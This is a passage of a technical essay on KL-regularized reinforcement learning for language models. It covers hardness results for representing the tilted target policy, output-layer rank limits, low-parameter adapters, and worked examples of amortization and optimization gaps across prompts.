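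They show how the soft value can complicate a simple reward in a task with two-token responses. The reward for the first token is a weighted sum of $d$ features, of which only $k$ have nonzero weights. A reward model can exploit this sparsity. The policy's weights for the first token must also include the soft value of what comes next, which in their construction involves many of the other features. With $n$ preference comparisons, the reward model's squared error shrinks like $k \log d / n$, while the error of a policy fitted directly to the comparisons shrinks no faster than $d/n$. This theorem shows that the target can be harder to learn than the reward from limited data. It doesn't show that a policy can't represent the target, because the policy class it assumes contains the target.

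The contrast between simple rewards and complicated generation is older than language models. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes how linguists in the 1990s adopted Optimality Theory, which replaced complex step-by-step procedures for producing a form with simpler descriptions of what makes one good. Computer scientists have a more exact version of this contrast. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find.

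*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to ICLR 2026, looks for such a *generation–verification gap* in Pythia language models that summarize text. A policy writes up to 25 summaries, a reward model picks the best one, and GPT-4o judges whether that summary is better than one written by a person. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters led to nearly the same win rates. With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, the larger reward models had no visible advantage over the smallest. Using a larger policy did raise the win rate.

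This is good evidence that a small network can judge summaries about as well as a large one. It is weaker evidence that a policy needs to be large in order to look ahead, because a larger policy also starts from a better reference policy. The larger policy's summaries would therefore win more often even if the tilted target were easy to represent.

In the main experiment with 1.4-billion-parameter models, another round of training on fresh samples ranked by a reward model raised a DPO-trained policy's win rate from 49.7 to 59.3 percent. If the reward model helps because judging is easier than writing, this gain should disappear when the two are equally hard. Two further tests checked this prediction. The first made writing easier by using two-word summaries, which need little look-ahead, and the extra round raised the win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2 percent. The second made judging harder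 by scoring each summary on its word overlap with a hidden summary written by a person, and the overlap score went from 0.354 to 0.352.

These results fit the idea that writing is harder than judging, but they don't measure whether the policy could represent its target. A theorem in the paper assumes that it can, by requiring the policy class to contain the optimal policy for every simple reward model under consideration.

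### A hardness theorem

Kim, Thonet and colleagues prove that the target can be out of reach for any efficient model that writes token by token. They start with a language model $a$ and a yes-or-no test $b$, and define the ideal filtered distribution as

$$g(y) = \frac{a(y)\, b(y)}{\sum_{y'} a(y')\, b(y')}$$

The distribution $g$ is the original model $a$ conditioned on passing the test $b$. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, $g$ is also the limit of the tilted target that Dymetman describes as $\beta$ approaches 0. A model is called efficient if it can compute its next-token distribution in time polynomial in the length of the prefix, which covers transformers and recurrent networks. The theorem states that, unless P equals NP, for some efficient model $a$ and efficient test $b$, no efficient token-by-token model has the distribution $g$.

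The proof uses a logic problem called 3SAT. A formula lists conditions on variables that are each true (1) or false (0), and the question is whether any assignment meets all of them. One formula in the paper requires "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$" and also "not $x_1$ or not $x_3$". The assignment 1, 1, 0 meets both conditions, while 0, 1, 0 fails the first. Checking an assignment is quick even for long formulas, but no known method can find one that meets every condition in polynomial time in every case.

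1. Let $a$ be a model that gives some probability to every text consisting of a formula followed by an assignment, whether or not the assignment is correct.
2. Let $b$ accept a text only if it has this format and the assignment meets every condition. The check takes polynomial time.
3. The filtered distribution $g$ then gives positive probability only to formulas followed by correct assignments.
4. Suppose that an efficient model had the distribution $g$. Give it any formula as a prefix and compute the prefix's probability, one token at a time.
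5. The probability is positive exactly when the formula has a solution. The model would therefore decide every 3SAT problem in polynomial time, which is possible only if P equals NP.

The formula is the hard part to generate because it comes before the solution. To write only solvable formulas, the model must determine whether a solution exists before it has written one.

The theorem describes a worst case, and many filters are easier. If the original model is an n-gram model, which looks only at the last few tokens, standard methods for finite automata give an exact token-by-token model that avoids or includes a chosen word. If the filter only requires the text to start with certain words, any language model can satisfy it by continuing from those words.

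The proof also depends on exact zeros. Softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, never outputs exactly zero when the scores are finite, so an ordinary network cannot match $g$ exactly even when the test forbids only one word. The theorem shows that the problem would remain even if a network could output zeros. It does not rule out a network that gives every wrong text a tiny probability and comes very close to $g$ in KL divergence.

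With $\beta$ above zero, the tilted target gives positive probability to everything that the reference policy does, so the argument from zeros no longer applies. A different calculation, which goes beyond their theorem, shows that an exact match is still hard. Put the formula in the prompt, let the response be an assignment of its $k$ variables, and let the reference policy choose among all $2^k$ assignments evenly. The reward is 1 for a correct assignment and 0 otherwise. If $N$ assignments are correct, then

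$$Z(x) = 1 + \frac{N}{2^k}\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

If an efficient policy matched the target exactly, we could use it to compute $N$, the number of correct assignments, efficiently. We would pick an assignment, check whether it is correct, compute its probability under the policy, and solve for $Z(x)$ and then for $N$. Counting the correct assignments is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

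But an exact match may be hard to achieve and hardly worth having. Take a formula with 40 variables and one solution:

| $\beta$ | Target probability of the solution | Shortfall of the reference policy (nats) | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ | less than $10^{-12}$ | less than $10^{-12}$ |
| 0.036 | about 0.5 | about 0.7 | about 0.025 |
| 0.01 | nearly 1 | about 72 | about 0.72 |

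At $\beta = 1$ the penalty is so strong that even the ideal policy almost never gives the solution, so a policy that ignores the formula loses almost nothing. Failing to find the solution causes a substantial loss once $e^{1/\beta}$ is comparable to the number of attempts the reference policy would need to find it. Computational hardness can therefore cause a large shortfall when $\beta$ is small and the initial success rate is low.

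Moving the formula from the response to the prompt also changes whether the loss counts as an approximation gap or an amortization gap. With the formula in the prompt, weights used for only one formula can store its solution, so the approximation gap can be zero. Weights shared across all formulas must solve each one, so the loss belongs to the amortization gap. In Kim, Thonet and colleagues' setting, the formula is part of the response and a single distribution covers all formulas, so the loss is an approximation gap.

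### Exact results for simplified transformers

The hardness theorem applies to any efficient model. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) examines what transformers in particular can express. It studies simplified transformers, including one in which each attention head attends to a single earlier position, because these correspond exactly to formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of symbols. It compares classifiers, which read a whole string and output one value as a reward model does, with models that output a next-token distribution after every prefix.

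To convert a classifier that accepts or rejects strings into a next-token model, they need to know whether each prefix has some continuation that the classifier accepts. This is a yes-or-no version of the soft value. They prove that the simplified transformers can always express it if the classifier accepts at least one string. However, their construction can make the formula exponentially longer, and no polynomial-time method can build such formulas in general unless P equals NP (or, for a richer logic, unless P equals PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory). They add that a short formula might exist but be hard to find. If real networks behave similarly, a policy class could contain a good approximation that training is unlikely to find, and the resulting shortfall would be an optimization gap.

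Another of their results is a counterexample to the idea that generating is always harder than judging. A transformer with limited numerical precision can generate exactly the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on, but cannot recognize them as a classifier. The generator only has to write whichever letter differs from the previous one, whereas the classifier has to verify the entire string at the end. So whether the policy has the harder task depends on the reward, and the claim that it does holds best when early tokens affect the reward through what comes much later.

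These results concern exact equality in models without position embeddings, which real transformers use to represent each token's position. Yang and colleagues also leave open which distributions a transformer can produce if it first writes out intermediate reasoning. That matters for current models, which can do part of the look-ahead in the text of the response.

### The width of the output layer

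The last step of a standard language model adds a more elementary restriction. As *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes it, the transformer summarizes the prefix as a vector $h$ of $D$ numbers, and a matrix converts this vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. In the slightly more general form that Yang and colleagues use, the log-probability of token $s$ is

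$$\log \pi_\theta(s \mid x, y_{<t}) = w_s \cdot h(x, y_{<t}) + b_s - c(x, y_{<t})$$

where $w_s$ and $b_s$ are fixed for each token and $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

These log-probabilities form a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every token. The table's rank, the number of independent patterns that its rows combine, is at most $D + 2$, however powerful the layers before the output are. If $D$ is 4,000 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the transformer cannot represent most tables of that shape. The reference policy's table satisfies the limit if that policy has the same architecture. The target's table is the reference table plus the soft values divided by $\beta$, and its rank may exceed the limit.

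For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the target probabilities after three different prefixes are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). A network with $D = 1$ can match any two of these distributions but not all three, because the prefixes share an output layer that restricts their log-odds to one straight line. A network with $D = 2$ can match all three.

The limit set by the model's width probably matters little in most text. Reverse KL weights each error by the policy's probability, so errors on tokens that the policy almost never writes add little to the divergence, and after many prefixes only a few tokens are plausible. The limit is more likely to matter where hundreds of tokens are plausible and the reward separates them differently for each prompt, as when the next word is a person's name and each prompt rules out an arbitrary set of names.

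### How few weights reinforcement learning needs

The results so far suggest that the target can be hard to represent. But the hardness results apply as problems grow without limit, while a training run has a finite set of prompts and a maximum response length. A large enough network could in principle store a table of next-token distributions for every prompt and partial response. Experiments with adapters also suggest that RL needs far less than a large network's full capacity.

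Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. Their shared inner dimension is the adapter's rank. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in RL on mathematics problems, with Llama-3.1-8B as the base model. The article's explanation is that RL provides little information relative to the adapter's size. If each sampled answer provides one bit, right or wrong, then 10,000 problems with 32 samples each provide 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters.

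Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the largest components of a frozen matrix $W$, written $U \Sigma V^\top$, and inserts a small matrix $R$ before the last factor. The result is the change that the method makes to $W$:

$$\Delta W = U \Sigma R V^\top, \qquad R = v_1 P_1 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

The matrices $P_1, \dots, P_u$ are random and stay fixed, so training changes only the numbers $v_i$. Many matrices can share the same $v_i$, so the number of trained parameters can be as low as one. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, training 13 parameters raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 percent. Supervised training on worked solutions with the same 13 parameters reached only 83 percent.

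They then trained on harder problems and averaged accuracy over six mathematics tests. The figures for the untrained models and for full fine-tuning come from another team's earlier study.

| Model | Untrained | About 200–250 parameters | About 400–500 parameters | About 100,000–130,000 parameters | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
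| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 43.7 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

For the 7B instruction-tuned model, training 196 parameters gave 87 percent of the improvement from full fine-tuning. For the mathematics model, it gave 29 percent, and even training 100,352 parameters gave only 80 percent.

The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so the adapter cannot have memorized separate answers to GSM8K's 7,500 training problems. One tiny shared change must have helped on many prompts. This is the best evidence here against a severe conflict between prompts, at least in mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They also warn that the result may not extend to fields such as science or creative writing. Llama models needed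 about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

More trainable weights don't always help either. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) increased the rank of LoRA adapters under GRPO and found that, at moderate batch sizes, performance collapsed beyond a certain rank and did not recover. Enlarging the policy class cannot make its best member worse, so the collapse is a failure of optimization. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) found that higher-rank adapters moved further from the reference policy in short runs with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. A low-rank adapter may therefore train more stably partly because it stays closer to the reference policy, which is a disadvantage if the target is far from it.

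These experiments compare the accuracy of small adapters with that of full fine-tuning. None of them compares either policy with its tilted target, and both could be far from it. The bit count has the same limitation, because it measures how much the training run reveals about the reward, not how much a network would need to store to match the target. The GSM8K runs of Morris and colleagues had no KL penalty, so they had no tilted target.

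The runs on harder problems used a penalty weight of 0.001. Taken at face value, that weight and a reward of 1 for a correct answer mean that the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$, so it is right almost every time on any problem that the reference policy has even a tiny chance of solving. Each percentage point of wrong answers then adds about 10 nats to the shortfall, or 0.01 in value. Full fine-tuning of the 7B instruction-tuned model reached 78.2 percent on MATH500, a standard test of competition problems, which would leave a shortfall of roughly 218 nats. The adapter with 13 parameters reached 74.6 percent, or about 254 nats. By this estimate, training all 7.6 billion parameters instead of 13 removes only about a seventh of the shortfall. We can't tell from the accuracies how much of the rest comes from the architecture, from sharing the weights, or from training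 that never found the correct answers.

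## Working out the best shared policy in a small case

With two prompts and one trainable weight, we can calculate the tilted targets, the best shared policy and the amortization gap by hand. The same case leads to two general formulas, one for prompts that a policy cannot distinguish and one for prompts that it can partly distinguish.

### Two prompts and one weight

Prompt 1 is the two-response prompt from the first section, where the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0. On prompt 2, the rewards are reversed. Prompt 1 makes up 80 percent of the training data and prompt 2 makes up the other 20 percent. For example, A might be a technical explanation and B a plain one, with specialists sending prompt 1 and beginners sending prompt 2. As before, $\beta$ is 1.

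The policy's only weight, $\theta$, is the *logit* of A, the logarithm of the odds of A against B. The probability of A is therefore $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$ for both prompts.

Setting $\theta = 1$ produces the target for prompt 1 exactly, and $\theta = -1$ does the same for prompt 2, so the approximation gap is zero. There is also no optimization gap, because the best shared weight is easy to find. The whole loss is therefore amortization gap.

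The average reward is $0.8p + 0.2(1-p)$, or $0.2 + 0.6p$. Subtracting the penalty gives

$$J = 0.2 + 0.6\,p - \beta\big[\,p \log 2p + (1-p)\log 2(1-p)\,\big], \qquad \frac{dJ}{dp} = 0.6 - \beta \log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.6 - \beta\theta$$

The derivative is zero at $\theta = 0.6/\beta$. When $\beta = 1$, the best shared policy has a logit of 0.6 and gives A a probability of 0.646 on both prompts.

| Policy | Probability of A (prompt 1, prompt 2) | Value lost on prompt 1 | Value lost on prompt 2 | Average value lost |
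|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, unchanged | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Best shared policy | 0.646, 0.646 | 0.018 | 0.309 | 0.0758 |
| Separate targets | 0.731, 0.269 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training improves the average but makes the policy worse on prompt 2. The probability of the better response to that prompt falls from 0.5 to 0.354, and prompt 2, the rarer prompt, accounts for about four fifths of the remaining loss. This policy is the exact maximum of the objective for its policy class, so the decline is not due to a bug or a bad reward.

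A smaller $\beta$ moves the shared policy further toward A. At $\beta = 0.1$, the shared logit is 6, the policy gives A with probability 0.998 on both prompts, and the value lost rises to about 0.200. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy always gives A and loses the entire reward on prompt 2, a loss of 0.2 averaged over the two prompts.

### Prompts that the policy cannot tell apart

The logit of 0.6 is an instance of a rule that holds for any number of prompts and responses. Let $\rho(x)$ be the frequency of prompt $x$, and suppose that the policy can take any shape $q(y)$ but must use the same one for every prompt. Its average divergence to the targets is

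$$\sum_x \rho(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q,\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_y q(y)\Big[\log q(y) - \sum_x \rho(x) \log \pi^*(y \mid x)\Big]$$

The inner sum is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean of the targets. Dividing that mean by its total over all responses, $C$, turns it into a probability distribution $g$:

$$g(y) = \frac{1}{C}\prod_x \pi^*(y \mid x)^{\rho(x)}, \qquad \sum_x \rho(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q,\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathrm{KL}(q, g) - \log C$$

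Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q$ equals $g$. So the best shared policy is the normalized geometric mean of the targets, and its shortfall is $-\log C$. In the two-prompt case, the geometric mean before normalizing is $0.731^{0.8} \times 0.269^{0.2} = 0.599$ for A and 0.328 for B. These sum to $C = 0.927$, which gives A a probability of 0.646 and a shortfall of $-\log 0.927 = 0.0758$, as before.

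Statisticians have long used this formula to combine the opinions of several experts. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) gives the theorem for reverse KL under the name log-linear pooling, and *Information from coincidences* (2026) includes the result that the minimum equals $-\log C$. If the two arguments of the divergence are swapped, the best compromise is the ordinary weighted average. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) presents both rules. The two averages nearly agree at $\beta = 1$, where the ordinary one gives A a probability of 0.639, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the ordinary average gives 0.800 and the geometric mean gives 0.998.

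Substituting the formula for the tilted target shows what happens to the reward:

$$g(y) \;\propto\; \prod_x \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\rho(x)} \;\times\; \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x \rho(x)\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

The shared policy tilts according to each response's average reward over the prompts, here 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If a response earns the same bonus on every prompt, averaging doesn't change the bonus, so the policy applies it in full. When rewards differ between prompts, averaging partly cancels them.

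A geometric mean can also favour a response that is not the most likely one under any prompt's target. Suppose that two equally common prompts have targets of (0.899, 0.001, 0.100) and (0.001, 0.899, 0.100) over three responses. The first two responses are each very unlikely under one of the targets, so their geometric means are only 0.030, while the third response's is 0.100. After normalization, the shared policy gives the third response a probability of 0.625, whereas an arithmetic mean would give it 0.100.

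### A check from networks with missing inputs

Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021) derived the same rule in *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*. They studied inference networks for sequences, which resemble the encoders of variational autoencoders but estimate an unseen state at each moment. To save computation, designers often show these networks only past observations, although the true posterior also depends on future ones. All sequences with the same past must then share one approximate posterior. Bayer and colleagues show that training drives this shared posterior to the normalized exponential of the average log posterior, which is again the geometric mean.

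The result surprised them because someone who knows only the past should believe the ordinary average of the possible posteriors. One of their illustrations has two well-separated posteriors, and the trained compromise is a narrow peak between them, where neither has much probability. They explain that a product is small wherever any one of its factors is close to zero, whereas an ordinary average needs only one large term to be large.

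The paper's simplest worked example needs a correction. The data $x$ follow a standard normal distribution, and the posterior for the unseen $z$, given $x$, is a Gaussian with variance 0.1 and a mean of about $0.95x$. For a network that does not receive $x$ as input, the paper reports an optimal variance of about 0.011, but its own formula gives 0.1. Multiplying Gaussians narrows them, but the exponents in a geometric mean add up to one, so the width stays the same when all the Gaussians are equally wide. The corrected compromise is still poor. It is centred on zero with variance 0.1, although $z$ has a variance of 1 when $x$ is unknown, and its average KL divergence to the true posteriors is 4.5 nats.

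The experiments by Bayer and colleagues support the existence of a gap more than they test the formula. On handwritten digits that arrive one row at a time, a model whose inference network saw only the past reached a lower bound of −98.99 on the log-likelihood, against −88.45 for a model whose network saw the whole image. But each generative model was trained alongside its network, so the difference of 10.5 nats also includes how the generative model adapted. On traffic speeds near Seattle, a network that saw the first seven observations at the start and only the past afterward did as well on test data as one that saw everything (−2.75 against −2.78). Bayer and colleagues expect no gap where the missing inputs add no information about the unseen state.

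They call the loss a *conditioning gap* and keep it separate from the amortization gap, because a larger network cannot recover an input it never receives. A language model receives its whole prompt, so the geometric-mean rule applies to it only in the limiting case where its trainable weights cannot make it respond differently to some prompts, as in the one-weight policy. Under the definitions used here, the resulting loss is part of the amortization gap, since separate weights for each prompt would remove it.

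### Prompts that share some of their features

Most pairs of prompts in a real network fall between complete separation and complete confusion. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, derive the best shared policy for this general case when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point.

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the reference policy and $\delta$ the change training makes to them. The derivation uses the *score* $\phi(x,y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$, a vector of the rates at which the log-probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ changes with each weight.

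1. To first order, the expected reward changes by $\delta^\top h$, where $h = \mathbb{E}[\phi\, r]$ is the ordinary policy gradient. The average runs over prompts and the reference policy's responses.
2. The KL penalty has no first-order term, because it is at its minimum when the policy equals the reference. To second order it is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$, where $F = \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$ is the *Fisher information matrix*.
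3. The objective is therefore approximately a constant plus $\delta^\top h - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$. Its maximum is at

$$\delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}F^{-1}h$$

If some change to the weights leaves the policy unchanged, $F$ has no inverse, and we use a pseudo-inverse instead. The direction $F^{-1}h$ is the *natural gradient*. *A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2001) introduced it to RL. It is the direction of steepest ascent when the size of a step is measured by the change in the policy's distributions, rather than by the change in the weights as for an ordinary gradient. For large $\beta$, KL-regularized training therefore amounts to a single natural-gradient step of size $1/\beta$.

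Kakade also proves that the natural gradient solves a least-squares problem. Applied here, that theorem turns the formula for the weights into one for the policy. Let $\tilde r(x,y)$ be the centred reward, meaning the reward minus its average over the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. Then

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\approx\; w^\top \phi(x,y), \qquad w = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\tilde r(x,y) - v^\top\phi(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

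The left side is the policy's *implicit reward*, which is, up to a constant for each prompt, the reward for which the policy would be exactly optimal. So training fits the scores to the true centred reward by weighted least squares, with each squared error weighted by the prompt's frequency times the response's reference probability. Centring the reward doesn't change the fit, because the scores average to zero on every prompt.

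A further step, which Gopalan and colleagues do not take, gives the value lost. If the policy could take any shape on each prompt, the fit would be perfect, and its value would exceed the reference policy's by about $\mathbb{E}[\tilde r^2]/2\beta$. The best shared policy gains only $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top\phi)^2]/2\beta$. In a least-squares fit the residual is uncorrelated with the fitted part, so subtracting one gain from the other leaves

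$$\text{value lost} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\tilde r - w^\top\phi\big)^2\Big]$$

This includes any approximation gap. Repeating the fit with separate weights for each prompt and subtracting the remaining loss isolates the amortization gap.

In the two-prompt case, the centred reward of A is 0.5 on prompt 1 and −0.5 on prompt 2, and its score is 0.5 on both. The least-squares weight is 0.6, so the fitted reward of A is 0.3 on both prompts. The residuals for A are 0.2 on prompt 1 and −0.8 on prompt 2, and those for B have the opposite signs. Their weighted mean square is $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$. Half of this gives an estimated loss of 0.08, compared with the exact value of 0.0758.

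| $\beta$ | Shared logit | Exact value lost | Estimated value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.0758 | 0.0800 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.200 | 0.800 |

The formula for the weights gives the exact logit in every row, because the policy's logit is linear in its weight and the averaged reward is a multiple of the policy's only feature. *Compatible Natural Gradient Policy Search* (2019) shows a similar exactness for steps that limit the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. The estimate of the loss, however, is four times too large at $\beta = 0.1$, and the penalty weight of 0.001 in some of the experiments by Morris and colleagues is far outside the range where the estimate is accurate. At that weight, the projection can at most describe an early stretch of training, before the policy has moved far.

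The projection also shows which changes to the reward have no effect. In the two-prompt case, the policy depends only on the weighted average of the reward differences, which is $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$. A trainer who gave a reward of 0.75 for A on prompt 1 and nothing for either response on prompt 2 would get the same policy. Gopalan and colleagues prove more generally that, for large $\beta$, two rewards lead to the same shared policy whenever their difference has no average correlation with the scores. An appendix to *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) credits Konda and Tsitsiklis with the underlying observation that when a policy has limited representational power, its gradient depends on only part of the reward signal.

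*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses a counterpart of the residual, the compatible function approximation error, which measures how well the policy's own features can capture each action's advantage over the average action. When a response counts as a single action, its advantage under the reference policy is its centred reward.

The result also depends on how the errors are weighted. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), where the ideal update may also lie outside the policy class, considers a fit that limits the largest squared error in any logit, however rare the prompt. Here that fit would give a logit of 0, halfway between 1 and −1. The policy would stay at the reference, so performance on prompt 2 would be no worse than before training. In preference losses such as DPO, the weighting depends on how often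 each pair of responses appears in the data.

### A second weight on a faint feature

A large network has billions of weights, so it will usually have some feature that separates two prompts. Give the small policy one as well. A second weight, $\theta_2$, multiplies a feature that equals 0.1 on prompt 1 and −0.1 on prompt 2:

$$\text{logit of A on prompt 1} = \theta_1 + 0.1\,\theta_2, \qquad \text{logit of A on prompt 2} = \theta_1 - 0.1\,\theta_2$$

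With $\beta = 1$, the target logits are 1 and −1, and the policy produces both when $\theta_1 = 0$ and $\theta_2 = 10$. The targets are now realizable, so the amortization gap is zero.

Gradient ascent takes a long time to find these weights. Near the starting point, the objective has the quadratic form derived above, with

$$F = 0.25 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.06 \\ 0.06 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

The factor of 0.25 is $p(1-p)$ at $p = 0.5$. The 0.06 is the average of the second feature, $0.8 \times 0.1 - 0.2 \times 0.1$, and the 0.01 is its mean square. The eigenvalues of $F$ are 0.2509 and 0.00159. The eigenvector for the larger one is almost entirely the shared weight, and the other is almost entirely the weight that separates the prompts. Each gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\beta\lambda$, so the error shrinks about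 157 times more slowly along the second eigenvector than along the first.

With a step size of 0.1, the quadratic approximation gives the following losses. It starts slightly above the exact loss of 0.120.

| Gradient steps | Value lost, one weight | Value lost, two weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.077 |
| 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.080 | 0.003 |

After 100 steps, the policy with two weights gives A a probability of 0.64 on prompt 1 and 0.63 on prompt 2. It behaves almost exactly like the policy that cannot distinguish the prompts, and its training curve has nearly flattened. But here the same loss is an optimization gap instead of an amortization gap, because the policy class contains the targets and training did not reach them in 100 steps.

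The slowdown depends mainly on the square of the feature's size. If the prompts were equally common, a feature of size 0.1 would make the ratio exactly 100. The unequal frequencies raise it to 157, because a feature that is positive on 80 percent of the data partly duplicates the shared weight. A feature of size 0.01 would give a ratio of about 15,600.

A natural-gradient step removes the problem by dividing out the difference in scale. From the starting point, one step of size $1/\beta$ gives exactly $\theta_1 = 0$, $\theta_2 = 10$. Kakade found a similarly large benefit in a two-state example, where staying in one state earned a reward of 1 and staying in the other earned 2. The policy initially spent 80 percent of its time in the poorer state. Ordinary gradient ascent learned fastest where the policy spent most of its time, so the policy first learned to stay there, and its share of time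 in the better state fell from 20 percent to about one in ten million. The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times sooner.

For a large language model, though, the full Fisher matrix is far too big to store or invert. Approximations often add a small constant to its diagonal for stability, which weakens the correction most where the feature is faintest. Kakade added about 0.001. In the two-weight case, one step would then cover 61 percent of the distance along the slow direction, but with a feature of size 0.01 it would cover less than 2 percent. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which scale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, would also help in the two-weight case because the faint feature has its own weight. In a transformer, the slow direction more likely combines many weights, so rescaling each one separately may not speed up progress much.

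Slow learning of this kind can occur even without a faint feature. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied two contexts with two actions each, where each context rewarded a different action. Their policy had a separate weight for each context and one shared bias, so it could learn both contexts perfectly. The shared bias made the two contexts' gradients conflict, with a cosine similarity of −1/2 at every setting of the weights. Learning one context often suppressed the other, and progress then almost stopped because the policy rarely sampled the other context's rewarded action. About 20 percent of runs that started with low performance passed through an extremely flat plateau. Removing the shared bias eliminated the plateaus, as did replacing the policy's own samples with supervised labels.

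The slowdown that Schaul and colleagues found without a KL penalty also appears in the two-weight policy when $\beta$ is 0.1. The shared weight first moves both logits towards 6, where $p(1-p)$ has fallen from 0.25 to 0.0025. Every gradient is multiplied by $p(1-p)$, so learning along the faint direction becomes about 100 times slower still. By then the policy gives the better response to prompt 2 only once in about 400 attempts.

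## Predicting the systematic errors

In the two-prompt case, the best shared policy does badly on one particular prompt, and we can work out the direction of its error beforehand. For larger policies, we can use the least-squares projection to predict which prompts a shared policy will handle poorly and what its errors will look like. The predictions below are derived mathematically for small policies and are conjectures for large language models. Most of the observations that would support them could also have another cause.

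### Rare prompts and faint details

Errors should concentrate on rare prompts, because the training objective multiplies each prompt's error by the prompt's frequency. Suppose two prompts call for opposite responses and the policy has a single weight, as before. If the common prompt has frequency $\rho$, the squared error in the log-odds is $(\rho/(1-\rho))^2$ times larger on the rare prompt than on the common one. This ratio is 16 for an 80/20 split and 361 for a 95/5 split.

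The prediction applies only to rare prompts that resemble common ones but need a different response. A rare prompt whose target resembles the targets of common prompts benefits from training on those prompts. A rare prompt on an unrelated subject may depend on features that no other prompt uses, in which case the shared weights can fit it without compromise.

Rare prompts can also have larger errors because training samples them less often, or because a learned reward model was trained on few examples like them. Changing the mix of prompts helps to separate these causes. If we swap the two frequencies in the small case, the large error moves to the other prompt, although no reward has changed. A mistake in the reward would stay with the same prompt. An error from undersampling would also move, but it should shrink with further training.

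The policy should also under-react to details that separate similar prompts, because a least-squares fit reproduces only the part of the reward that the policy's features can express and averages away the rest. The reaction to a detail can be measured with two prompts that differ only in that detail. It is the difference in a response's log-odds between the prompts under the policy, divided by the difference under the two targets. This ratio is 1 for a perfect policy and 0 for the policy with one weight. For the policy with a second weight on a faint feature, it is about 0.02 after 100 gradient steps and 0.15 after 1,000, so slow training can cause under-reaction too.

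For a language model, the detail might be a "not" in the middle of a long question, or a patient's age in a medical one. Before attributing the error to the policy, we would need to know that the reward depends on the detail. If the reward is the same with or without the "not", the target also depends too weakly on it.

### Effects that cross from one prompt to another

Suppose a trainer raises the reward of response $y'$ to prompt $x'$ by a small amount $\Delta$ and leaves every other reward alone. The formula $\delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}F^{-1}h$ from the previous section gives the effect on any response $y$ to any prompt $x$:

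$$\text{change in } \log \pi(y \mid x) \;\approx\; \frac{\Delta}{\beta}\;\rho(x')\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x')\;\phi(x,y)^\top F^{-1}\phi(x',y')$$

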